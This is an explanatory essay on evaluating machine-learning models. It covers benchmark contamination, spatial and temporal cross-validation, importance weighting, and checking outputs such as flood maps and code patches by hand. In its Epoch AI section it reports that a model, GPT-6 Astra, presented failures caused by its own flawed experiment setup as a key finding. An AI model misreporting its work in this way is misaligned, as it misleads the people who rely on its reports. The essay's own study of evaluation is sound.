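For a language model, the date that matters is the training cut-off, when its training text ends. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how this affected tests of programming ability. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a public software project and asks for a fix, which the project's own tests then check. Both the report and the original fix are public, so the training text can include them. OpenAI released a human-checked version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. In February 2026 it announced that the benchmark no longer measured the abilities of the strongest models, partly because of this exposure.

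OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved greatly in that time, but the score alone can't separate better programming from earlier exposure to the tasks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted signs of memorisation on the benchmark, and Anthropic reported that its memorisation screens flagged a subset of problems for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit found about 30% of the public tasks broken. Newer tasks would not have prevented that, since new tasks can also be badly written.

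In earlier research, Ganhotra, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) tried to measure the effect of exposure directly. They compared questions in two sets of short programming exercises by how closely each question resembled text in the models' training data. Scores differed by 32% to 62.5% between the most and least similar questions. Some of that gap may not be due to exposure, because exercises that appear widely on the web are often the easy ones.

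Splitting the questions by date gives a better comparison. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming problems with their dates, so that a tester can score a model only on problems from after its cut-off. A drop at the cut-off suggests exposure, but later problems may also be harder. A second model with a later cut-off can help to separate the two explanations. These figures are invented:

| Model | Problems from spring | Problems from autumn | Drop |
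|---|---|---|---|
| Training ended in summer | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Training ended in winter | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

The second model could have been trained on both sets, so its drop of 5 points is a rough estimate of how much harder the autumn problems were. The other 15 points are the advantage of training on text that includes the period. That advantage may come from memorised answers or from useful knowledge, such as how a new software library works, and only memorised answers would make the score misleading. The comparison also assumes that the autumn problems are harder for both models to the same degree. It will soon be out of date, because the next model will be newer than the autumn problems and could have been trained on them.

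### When shuffling is valid

Forecasters have a reply to the claim that shuffled cross-validation is always wrong for data in time order. Bergmeir and colleagues showed that it can be valid for autoregressive models, which predict the next value of a series from its own recent values:

y(t) = g(y(t − 1), …, y(t − p)) + e(t)

Each row of the training data holds p past values and the value that followed them, y(t). Neighbouring rows overlap heavily, but this causes no leak if the p past values contain everything in the past that helps to predict y(t). The remaining error e(t) is then unrelated to the errors in neighbouring rows, so a model that trains on those rows learns more about g, the function linking past values to y(t), and nothing about e(t). Shuffling also lets every row serve as a test case, so the estimate is less noisy than one from only the last stretch of the series.

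The argument holds only if the series is stationary, meaning that its behaviour doesn't change over time, and the model includes enough past values to make its errors uncorrelated. A forecaster can test the second condition by checking whether successive errors are correlated. If last month's error helps to predict this month's, the model has missed something that persists, and shuffling lets the model learn it from neighbouring rows. Few of the datasets above would meet these conditions. Malware families, for example, persist for months, and their mix changes from year to year.

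Shuffling can also be right for data that change over time, if the model will never have to predict the future. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same records of card payments. One looks for fraud among past payments that nobody has investigated yet. Those payments come from the same months as the labelled ones, so a random split estimates her model's accuracy fairly, and a time-ordered split would make it look too low. The other wants to block fraudulent payments as they arrive, so a random split would overstate his model's accuracy.

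## The case for matching the test to the intended use

The two analysts need different tests because they will use the same model differently. Carles Milà, Jan Linnenbrink, Jakub Nowosad, Hanna Meyer and others have made this idea a general rule for environmental maps. They argue that a test should be as hard as the real task, and that keeping test points independent of training points is the wrong goal. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) explain in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that cross-validation creates artificial prediction tasks by leaving data out, and that those tasks need to resemble the predictions the model makes when it fills in the map.

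On this view, both sides of the dispute over spatial tests are partly right. Random folds suit a dataset with labels spread over the whole map, and held-out regions suit a model that will be used where there are no labels. Most datasets fall in between, with many labels in a few places and large gaps elsewhere. In 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues called this range the "extrapolation continuum". They place a dataset on it by comparing the distances from each training point to the nearest other training point with the distances from each place on the map to the nearest training point.

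### Six points on a line

Suppose a team has training points at 0, 1, 2, 20, 21 and 22 km along a road and needs a prediction at every kilometre from 0 to 30. The distance to the nearest training point roughly measures how hard each prediction is.

| Situation | Distance to nearest training point | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Test that leaves out one point at a time | 1 km for every point | 1 km |
| Test that leaves out one cluster at a time | 18 to 20 km | 19 km |
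| Real use | 0 to 9 km | 3.8 km |

Suppose also that the model's error rate is 10% at a training point and rises by one percentage point per kilometre. The true error rate over the 31 predictions is then 13.8%. Leaving out single points gives an estimate of 11%, which is too low. Leaving out clusters gives 29%, which is far too high, even though this makes the test points much more independent of the training points.

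### Matching the distances

Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, describe an algorithm that searches for folds with realistic distances. Its full name is k-fold nearest neighbour distance matching. Let G_use(r) be the share of prediction points that have a training point within distance r, and G_test(r) the same share for test points during cross-validation. The mismatch between them is the Wasserstein distance:

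W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr

W is the area between the two curves, which equals the average number of kilometres by which the test distances would have to change to match the real ones. In the example, W is 3.2 km when the team leaves out single points and 15.2 km when it leaves out clusters.

The algorithm needs the training points, the area to be mapped and the number of folds, k. It then works as follows:

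1. Check whether the training points are clustered, by testing whether they lie closer to each other than the prediction points lie to them. If they are not clustered, use ordinary random folds and stop.
2. Otherwise, group the training points into q clusters by location. Repeat this for up to 100 values of q, from k up to the number of training points.
3. Where there are more clusters than folds, merge them into k folds. To keep neighbouring clusters apart, line the clusters up along the direction in which the points spread most and put adjacent ones into different folds.
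4. Calculate W for every candidate set of folds and keep the set with the smallest value.

Using a few big clusters makes the test hard because many test points are far from the training data. As the clusters get smaller and more numerous, the test becomes closer to leaving out single points. The best number of clusters is usually somewhere in between.

No split of the six points on the road works well. Every split produces test distances of 1 km, 2 km or at least 18 km, but 19 of the 31 predictions are 3 to 9 km from a training point. The smallest possible W is 2.8 km, hardly better than the W from leaving out single points. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues warn about this problem and advise users to look at the two curves before trusting the score. Meyer and Pebesma add that a dataset with only a few clusters contains long distances but little independent information about errors at those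 distances.

In a simulation for Spain and Portugal, the team drew 100 training points in five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated each pattern 100 times. The algorithm's error estimates were reasonably reliable for all five. Random folds were too optimistic for clustered points, and spatial folds were usually too pessimistic. Estimates also tended to be more accurate when W was smaller, and differences in W explained 60% to 73% of the variation in how far the estimates were off, depending on the metric.

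In a second simulation, of western Europe, W explained only 28% of that variation, and the algorithm's estimates were too optimistic for the most strongly clustered points. The team suspects that environmental differences, as well as distance, matter over a whole continent.

### The 2026 simulation

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer then tested the algorithm on the Amazon biomass map that critics of spatial cross-validation had used in their simulation. They drew training points in four patterns: at random, with some areas missed, in clusters, and all in one region while the model mapped another. For each pattern, they repeated the following 100 times: they drew the points, trained a random forest, estimated its RMSE with random folds, spatial blocks and distance matching, and compared the estimates with the true RMSE over the whole map.

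Random folds and spatial blocks produced the same kinds of error as in the original simulation. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three patterns, so a team using it would not have had to decide in advance whether random or spatial folds suited its data.

In the fourth pattern, every kind of cross-validation was too optimistic. Blocks and distance matching could reproduce the long distances to the new region much better than random folds, but no method could reproduce the region's conditions. For example, if none of the training points come from a very wet forest, dividing them differently won't test the model on one.

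Matching the test to the intended use also requires knowing where the model will be used. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues say that their algorithm cannot be used if the prediction area is unknown before training, and that a large change of area may call for a new evaluation. Ordinary spatial tests therefore still have a role. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*, compared methods on 100 artificial landscapes and found that spatial folds generally gave better estimates than random ones, especially when the spatial folds combined groups of neighbouring test points with a buffer. They aimed to estimate how a model performs on independent data, which they distinguish from the accuracy of a particular map. Someone who publishes a model for unknown users may care more about its performance on independent data.

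### Weighting the test points

Labelled places can differ from the rest of a map in ways other than distance. In the simulated campaign in Goriška, the labels came too often from large parcels. Zaytar and colleagues found that distance matching barely reduced the overestimate of macro F1 there, but in Bouches-du-Rhône it turned the overestimate into a small underestimate.

Another approach is to keep the test points but count some of them more than others. Let p(x) be how common an input x is in the labelled data and q(x) how common it is where people will use the model. Then

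L(Q) = E[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) from P, with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Importance weighting counts inputs as if they appeared in the test with frequency q(x) instead of their actual frequency, p(x). It does this by multiplying each input's contribution to the score by q(x) / p(x).

Suppose a team has labelled 900 valley fields and 100 hillside fields, but 40% of the fields in the region are on hillsides. Each valley field gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 and each hillside field a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. If the model is wrong on 10% of the valley fields and 30% of the hillside fields, the unweighted error rate is 12%. The weighted rate, which estimates the error rate across the region, is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%.

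The correction makes the estimate noisier, because it relies heavily on the 100 hillside fields. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights, this equals the number of labels. In the example it is 500, so weighting reduces precision about as much as throwing away half of the team's labels would.

### Where the weights come from

Nobody knows p(x) for a typical dataset, so the weights have to be estimated. De Bruin and colleagues used location alone. They estimated how densely the labelled points lie around each test point and set its weight to one divided by that density. The error estimate is then

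RMSE = √(Σ wᵢ eᵢ² / Σ wᵢ)

where eᵢ is the model's error at point i. They recommend this for moderately clustered points. Where the sample leaves large gaps, they advise teams to collect more data or map a smaller area.

Zaytar and colleagues instead estimated weights from satellite embeddings. They trained a second classifier to distinguish labelled parcels from parcels drawn at random across the whole region. A labelled parcel's weight is (1 − s) / s, where s is the classifier's estimated probability that the parcel belongs to the labelled set. A parcel that looks typical of the labelled set, with s = 0.9, gets a weight of 0.11, while one that looks more like the rest of the region, with s = 0.2, gets 4.

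These are the average errors in estimated macro F1, for the collection habit that caused the largest gap in each region:

| Region | Random folds | 5 km blocks | Distance matching | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goriška | +0.192 | +0.181 | +0.186 | +0.058 |
| Vaucluse | +0.170 | +0.166 | +0.158 | +0.067 |
| Hérault | +0.119 | +0.115 | +0.118 | +0.010 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône | +0.111 | +0.031 | −0.035 | −0.032 |
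| Osnabrück | +0.026 | +0.010 | +0.024 | +0.004 |

Weighting removed most of the three largest errors, while blocks and distance matching barely changed them. The team's main method, which also uses the model's predictions on unlabelled parcels, did about as well as weighting alone, so most of the benefit came from the weights.

The averages make both methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because a real team runs only one campaign and can't average out the noise. Across all regions and collection habits, the typical error in a single run was 0.057 with random folds and 0.043 with weighting. In Osnabrück, where there was little bias to remove, the researchers' main method made a typical single estimate worse.

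In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) sort the places on the map into classes by environment and distance to the nearest training point. They then weight the test points so that each class makes up the same share of the weighted test set as of the map. To get test points at many distances from the training data, they remove training points within a buffer around each test point and vary the buffer's width.

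They compared methods on artificial landscapes with 200 training points. Distance matching removed the bias when the points were clustered, but not when they were sampled more heavily from one end of an environmental gradient. Only weighting by both environment and distance was nearly unbiased for every sampling pattern. These results agree with those from Goriška and suggest that distance matching works when distance is the main difference between the labelled places and the map.

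Weighting can also make a model look better. Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany with data from 503 monitoring stations. Half the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution varies more and is harder to predict. The weighted error estimates were typically 15% to 35% lower than the others because most of the map is rural. The true error over the whole country is unknown, so this case can't confirm the weighted estimates, which are also uncertain because the effective sample size was only 63.

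### When weights cannot help

Weighting fails if some conditions have no labels. If the team in the valley had never visited a hillside, the weight for hillside fields would be 0.4 / 0, and there would be no hillside errors to apply it to. Zaytar and colleagues gave every parcel in their simulations at least a small chance of selection, but real field teams may never reach some places.

For a dataset from Kenya, cameras mounted on helmets photographed fields from the road. Each photo supplied two labels, "crop" for the field and "non-crop" for the camera's position. Every non-crop label therefore lies on a road, while trees cover 44% of the region to be mapped. Macro F1 was 0.93 with random folds and 0.76 with 5 km blocks. Zaytar and colleagues' main method gave 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.82, but this estimate relied on an effective sample size of 20, out of 2,478 labels. The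 0.61 is a good reason to distrust the 0.93, but it is a poor measure of how well the model would work.

Weighting also fails if the relation between input and answer has changed. The weights change how much each kind of input counts, but the errors still come from the old data. Suppose farmers on the unvisited hillsides grow a different crop on fields that look the same from above. The model could be wrong on most of those fields, and the weighted error rate would still be 18%. A future year poses the same problem, and nobody knows its q(x) yet.

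*How to Evaluate ML Models in Geospatial Settings?*, from the Hutchinson Lab, gives an example that probably involves both kinds of change. Researchers trained models to predict where the golden-crowned sparrow occurs in Alaska, using surveys of two national parks from 2004 to 2006, then tested them in a third park surveyed in 2008. The figures are error rates.

| Model | New park, 2008 | Random folds | Weighting | Blocks | Buffers |
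|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge classifier | 0.187 | 0.323 | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Linear SVM | 0.187 | 0.321 | 0.249 | 0.272 | 0.279 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.328 | 0.311 | 0.278 | 0.303 | 0.325 |
| Random forest | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.334 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.403 | 0.352 | 0.294 | 0.323 | 0.360 |

Weighting lowered the estimated error for every model, which brought the estimate closer to the true error for the two linear models and further from it for the other three. The new park had only 134 test points, so each true error rate is uncertain by about seven or eight percentage points either way. Even so, random folds clearly overstated the error of the linear models, and weighting clearly understated the error of naive Bayes. The models' only inputs were the shares of eight types of land cover, so they couldn't account for other differences between the parks or the years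 that may have affected sparrows.

### The area of applicability

If a team can't test part of a map, it can limit its claim to the rest. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) define the area of applicability as the area where the cross-validation error applies on average. They find this area by measuring how much each place differs from the training data in the model's inputs, such as rainfall and temperature, rather than by geographic distance.

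They first put all the inputs on the same scale and multiply each by its importance to the model, so that differences in an input the model hardly uses count for little. The dissimilarity index of a place k is then

DI(k) = d(k) / d̄

where d(k) is the distance from k to the most similar training point and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training points. An index of 0 means that the model trained on a point with identical inputs. An index above 1 means that the place is further from its most similar training point than two training points are from each other on average.

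The cut-off comes from the cross-validation. Each training point also gets an index, based only on comparison with points in other folds, because the model was trained on those points when it was tested on this one. Meyer and Pebesma tried several cut-offs in 972 simulated mapping tasks. When they accepted places with indices up to the 95th percentile of the training points' indices, the true error inside the accepted area was on average almost equal to the cross-validation error. The true error outside it was considerably higher. The method's later published version sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models.

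The six points on the road show how the choice of test limits what a team can claim. Suppose position is the model's only input. If the team leaves out single points, every test distance is 1 km, so the later rule gives a cut-off of 1 km. The estimated error rate of 11% then applies to only nine of the 31 predictions, those from 0 to 3 km and from 19 to 23 km. If the team leaves out clusters, the cut-off is above 18 km and the area covers the whole road, but the estimated error rate rises to 29%. A harder test therefore gives a worse score that applies to a larger area. Teams that change their folds have to recalculate the area, as *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) points out.

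In the 2026 simulation, cross-validation scores agreed better with the true error when Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer counted only places inside the area of applicability. This partly fixes the failure in the new region, but people who need a map of the excluded places still have no score for them. The area also can't show whether the relation between input and answer has changed, because it depends only on inputs. A hillside that looks just like the valley would fall inside it even if its farmers grew something else.

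Meyer and Pebesma want mapmakers to grey out the parts of global maps that fall outside the model's area of applicability. In their 2022 article, they argue that publishing such maps with no reliable indication of their errors or limits is "not congruent with basic scientific integrity". They give the example of global soil maps that were made using other modelled maps and were then used to make maps of soil worms and forest potential. At each step, the mapmakers treated the earlier predictions as true values.

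### Which split supports which claim

Starting from the intended use applies to more than distances and weights. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, reviewed 137 studies that apply machine learning to floods, wildfires, droughts and other hazards. They set out what each kind of split can support and counted how many studies used it for their main result.

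| Split | Claim it can support | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The model works on more examples from the same data | 48 (35%) |
| Block split | It works at places separated by the chosen block size | 7 (5%) |
| Held-out year or season | It works in a new period, if all its inputs would have been available in time | 27 (20%) |
| Held-out event | It works on a new flood, fire or other event | 31 (23%) |
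| Held-out region | It works in a new area of that size, though similarity to the old area still matters | 25 (18%) |
| Held-out sensor | It works with data from a new instrument | 2 (1.5%) |

A study could fall into more than one row. Ninety-eight of the 137 also reported at least one test on a new event, region, period or sensor somewhere in the paper, so such tests are missing more from the headline results than from the research as a whole. The rows are not in order of difficulty, since a test on a distant region with a similar climate can be easier than a test on next year's weather in the region where the model was trained.

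Farajpoor and Narimani advise teams to decide who will act on the output, and when, before they choose how to split the data. An agency that maps flooded land to direct inspections can use satellite images taken after the water rose, and it needs a test on floods the model has not seen. An agency that issues warnings also needs a test on unseen floods, but that test can use only the rainfall and river data available before the peak.

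## The case for inspecting outputs as well as scores

An agency that uses a flood map to send out inspectors needs to know where the map's errors are, as well as how many there are. If the map misses the flooding in a whole town, no inspectors go there. An accuracy score doesn't show this, because it is an average over test points and would be the same if the errors were elsewhere. A map with an obvious fault can therefore score as well as one without. People who favour inspection want someone to look at what a model produces, whether a map, code or a report, before trusting its score.

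### A fault in 3% of the pixels

Many mapping models can't process a large satellite image in one go, so software cuts the image into square tiles, runs the model on each and joins the results. Suppose the tiles are 256 pixels wide and the model gets the outer two pixels on every side wrong. The share of wrong pixels is

1 − (252 / 256)² = 0.031

Where two tiles meet, their faulty margins form a strip four pixels wide, or 40 metres at 10-metre resolution. The strip cuts every field that crosses a tile edge. If the fields are squares 200 metres wide, lined up with the tiles but otherwise placed at random, the share that crosses an edge is

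1 − (1 − 200 / 2,560)² = 0.15

For fields 400 metres wide it is 29%. Anyone who opens the map will see a grid of straight lines across the countryside.

This fault would barely change the accuracy measured on random points. If the model is right on 90% of the other pixels, the fault lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.87. With 400 test points, the standard error is about 0.017, so a single test could easily miss the drop. About 12 of those points would fall in the strips, too few and too far apart for anyone to see a line in them. A much larger test would detect the drop but wouldn't reveal its cause.

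The same number of errors does far less harm when scattered. A common clean-up step gives each pixel the majority class among itself and its eight neighbours. If 3.1% of pixels were wrong at random, this step would leave fewer than one in 100,000 wrong inside a large field. It would not remove the strips, because most neighbours of a wrong pixel there are also wrong.

### Common faults in maps

In *Tiling and stitching segmentation output for remote sensing*, Huang, Reichman and colleagues (2018) studied what causes seams between image tiles. They trained neural networks to find buildings in aerial photographs of five cities, and solar panels in California. A pixel's label could change with its position in the tile, which often produced visible breaks where tiles met.

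The main cause was zero-padding. These networks calculate each pixel's value from the pixels around it, and many fill in zeros where those pixels are missing at the edge of a tile. The resulting distortion spreads further inward with each layer. After two layers that each use 3 × 3 pixels, only the centre pixel of a 5 × 5 image is unaffected. Huang and colleagues compared one network with and without padding and found that padding raised the error rate near the edges by as much as 35%. If that is a relative increase, an error rate of 10% would become 13.5%, which is a much smaller change than in the worked example and would hardly affect the average.

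An easy remedy is to let the tiles overlap and discard the outer part of each result, which Huang and colleagues think probably works better than averaging the overlapping parts. Models that outline whole objects have a related problem. According to *Remote SAMsing* (2026), they split an object that crosses a tile edge into fragments, and existing evaluation protocols don't check whether the outlines cover the whole image.

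Models that classify each pixel separately, such as Presto, don't use neighbouring pixels, so padding can't affect them in this way. They are more prone to speckle, meaning isolated wrong pixels, because nothing makes the labels of neighbouring pixels agree. In the Maine cropland maps, which came from a pixel-by-pixel model, Mughees and colleagues found most errors along field edges, in small clearings and in narrow or fragmented fields. The model rarely got a whole parcel wrong. Such errors may not matter for adding up the state's farmland, but they would matter for finding small farms.

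Fields merge when a model misses the track or hedge between them. Take two square fields, each 200 metres wide, separated by a track one pixel wide on a map with 10-metre pixels. A model that marks the track as crop gets only 20 of the 820 pixels wrong, or 2.4%. But the map now shows one field instead of two, which halves the field count and roughly doubles the average field size.

Clouds hide the ground from optical satellites, which can leave holes in a map, or blotches where the model had fewer clear images. A hole is dangerous if the map shows it in the same colour as dry land.

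Maps can change abruptly at borders where one model or set of labels gives way to another, as between continents in WorldCereal's older cropland system. Suppose one model wrongly marks 5% of its pixels as cropland, and the model across the border misses cropland in 5% of its pixels. If they make no other errors, both are 95% accurate, but the mapped share of cropland jumps by ten percentage points at the border even if the true share is the same on both sides.

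### Nineteen floods

In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) combined scores with inspection in a large test of flood mapping. They used a version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, a foundation model from NASA and IBM, that its developers had fine-tuned on 446 labelled images of 11 floods. Without training it further, the team mapped 19 other floods from 2017 to 2025 and compared the results with two existing flood products. One, from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, uses radar and marks only temporary floodwater. The other, OPERA, uses optical images and marks all surface water, including rivers and lakes.

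Average accuracy against the radar product was 90%, but average F1 was only 0.61. Two of the floods show how little the accuracy figure says:

| Flood | Accuracy | F1 | Separate patches per km² of mapped flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2023 | 92.1% | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Myanmar, 2024 | 93.3% | 0.24 | 30.1 |

The Myanmar map had the higher accuracy because most of the land was dry, just as a model that never finds a vineyard can have high accuracy where most of the land has none. F1 reveals that something went wrong, and the map shows what kind of errors the model made. In Libya the model mapped one coherent flood over bare ground, while in Myanmar it produced small, scattered false detections. Clouds hid about a third of the Myanmar area, and much of the cropland there has trees mixed in.

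The team measured this visual difference as patches per square kilometre, shown in the last column. All floods with fewer than 5 had an F1 above 0.7, and all those with more than 15 had an F1 of 0.5 or lower. Since calculating this requires no labels, an agency could do it during an ongoing flood and send the maps with the highest values to a person for checking. However, the cut-offs come from the same 19 floods and may not hold for others.

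The maps also help explain why the two reference products gave different scores. For a flood in Nigeria, the same predictions had an F1 of 0.38 against the radar product and 0.77 against OPERA. Many of the apparent false alarms against the radar product were in cropland and wetland, where the model seems to have detected waterlogged soil that the radar product does not label as flooded. Neither product is ground truth, so either score could misstate how well the model did.

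Kolluru and colleagues also kept a record of everything that went wrong while they built the system. They found 23 failure modes in four stages:

| Stage | Failure modes | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining and preparing images | 8 | 42% |
| Running the model and reassembling the map | 6 | 23% |
| Correcting the map afterwards | 5 | not reported |
| Comparing it with the reference | 4 | 12% |

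Many of these problems had little to do with the model. Maps in different coordinate systems failed to line up, and sensors used different codes for missing data. Small position errors built up when software put the tiles back together. Mountain shadows looked like water. The last stage caused the fewest interruptions of the three stages whose shares were reported, but its problems took the most work to fix.

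With these faults present, the first comparison with OPERA for a flood in Brazil gave a precision of 4.9% and a recall of 4.6%. After the team fixed the faults one by one, the same model had a precision of 82% and a recall of 72%. Anyone who saw only the first scores would probably have blamed the model. Laying one map over the other would quickly reveal the misalignment, but not every fault on the list. The final scores may be somewhat too high, because the team could see the results for this flood while it was making changes.

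Averages also hid the effect of corrections. Removing shadows and other false water reduced the total mapped flood area by less than 3%, but in Italy the reduction was 19%. The largest gap was between types of land, with the model's IoU at 52% on cropland and 4% in built-up areas, where a missed flood may matter most. *Flood Data Analysis on SpaceNet 8 Using Apache Sedona* (2024) examined another model's bad cases and found a similar failure in one scene, where the model missed an entire block of flooded buildings.

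### Code that passes its tests

Outside mapping, the best evidence comes from software. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, asked whether a project's maintainers would accept fixes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, and most of these patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had originally accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

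The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR attributes this to noise in the reviews and divides the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. Even after this adjustment, the automated scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would have failed review.

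The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or did not fix the bug. The acceptance rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but the reasons for rejection showed progress. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only stylistic faults, which are much easier to fix.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since each had only one attempt, whereas programmers usually revise a patch after comments. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models. METR also found signs that the gap was widening over time, but not when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

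An earlier METR review covered one model's work on 18 tasks, and METR's own staff judged the code. The later study is more convincing because it used real maintainers who did not know the source of the patches, and it measured how often they turned down human work.

Automated tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so a test may reject a different but valid solution. METR checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid patch for only one of the bugs.

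### Office work graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work, such as planning research and designing charts. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Staff would have rejected or revised every result.

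Reading the work showed why 65% was not good enough. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who knows the field would distrust the whole report, but the error might lose only a few points on a checklist. Inspection also identified work that a model could do. Fable 5.1 usually completed a basic charting task acceptably in one try, so Epoch dropped the task and now partly automates that step.

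A second round in November included two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, that roughly tie on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

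A small number of tasks can produce a gap as large as 17 points by luck. Suppose there were again 11 tasks and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% interval around the average difference would extend about 17 points either way, so the true gap could be close to zero. The tasks also come from one employer. Breaking down the benchmarks can reveal some differences with less work than inspecting outputs. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind in software engineering.

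The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter standard on a wider range of work. Human evaluators compare an AI's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Evaluators who inspect outputs can therefore track rapid progress as well as find failures.

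### How inspection can mislead

The most common objection to inspecting outputs is that people choose which examples to show. *Cropland Mapping using Geospatial Embeddings* (2025) compares several maps in one small window in southern Togo where they disagree. The map based on AlphaEarth embeddings marked some shrubs and trees as crops, while the Presto map left many trees out. This example proves that the fault exists but doesn't show how common it is. Mughees and colleagues chose their four published patches to cover a range of difficulty, which is more informative than showing only the best ones but still doesn't show how often errors occur. WorldCereal's published patches had a different weakness, because the models that produced them had trained on labels from the same countries.

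Judges can also see what they expect to see. A developer who has spent a year on a model may mistake a strange shape for a real field, while a sceptic may dismiss fields the model got right. Standards can drift even when nobody has a stake in the result. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety contest. Schipper wrote down the criteria first but later found that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. This is one judge's experience with eight reports, but the same could easily happen to someone checking their two-hundredth map patch.

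Wrong outputs that look good are the hardest to catch by inspection. Suppose one crop map gives every field a single clean colour but names the wrong crop in 20% of them, while another has the wrong crop in 10% of pixels, scattered as speckle. Most people would prefer the first map, although it is wrong twice as often and a majority vote within each field would fix nearly all of the second map's errors. Comparing the maps with a satellite image won't help them much if the crops look alike from above. Inspection is good at finding seams, holes and impossible shapes, but checking whether the crop is right still requires labels from the ground.

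A model may also produce a convincing picture from memorized training data, as the driving models did when they drew roads outside every camera's view. Their maps would have looked impressive to anyone who checked only streets from the training drives.

### A protocol for visual checks

Somebody has to notice a fault in a model's outputs before anyone thinks of measuring it. Once a fault that matters has been found, the best solution is often to include it in the score. For example, a team that sees seams between the tiles of a map can count how often neighbouring pixels have different classes across tile edges and compare that with pairs inside tiles. If the rates are 8% and 2%, the map has seams. This check needs no labels.

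The following steps deal with most of the objections:

1. Write the list of defects before opening the map, with a rule for each. A seam might be a straight break at least 500 metres long that does not follow a road, river or field boundary.
2. Draw patches at random from the whole map. Then add hard cases, such as cloudy mountains, national borders and areas of tiny fields, and report them separately. Only the random patches can show how common a defect is.
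3. Include places and years outside the training data, and map them with a model that has never had labels from them.
4. Hide which model made each map, shuffle the order and show a detailed image of the same place beside it.
5. Have at least two people rate every patch separately, and report how often they agree.
6. Publish the full set of random patches, including the ugly ones.

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends two further safeguards for tests of AI agents: a pilot study to check the human judges and control submissions to check the grading. In a map check, the controls could be patches with a deliberately added seam and patches that an expert has drawn by hand. If the raters miss the added seams, their failure to find seams elsewhere is weak evidence that there are none. METR's human-written code patches served a similar purpose. They showed that the maintainers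 rejected about a third of good work, which would otherwise have counted entirely against the models.

Raw agreement can flatter the raters when defects are rare. Suppose two people rate 100 patches. Both mark the same 4 as defective, each marks another 4 that the other passes, and they agree that the remaining 88 are fine. They agree on 92% of patches, but two people who each marked 8 patches at random would agree on about 85%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

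kappa = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These raters agreed on only 4 of the 12 patches that either of them marked, so the rule for that defect probably needs rewriting.

Raters also need some wide views as well as close ones, because small patches can miss some errors. With tiles 2.56 km wide, a randomly placed patch 1 km wide has a 37% chance of containing no tile edge, in which case it can't show a seam. A jump at a national border may be visible only in a view of the whole country.

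People also tend to conclude too much from a clean result. If a defect affects a share r of all patches, the chance that n random patches contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 30 patches gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

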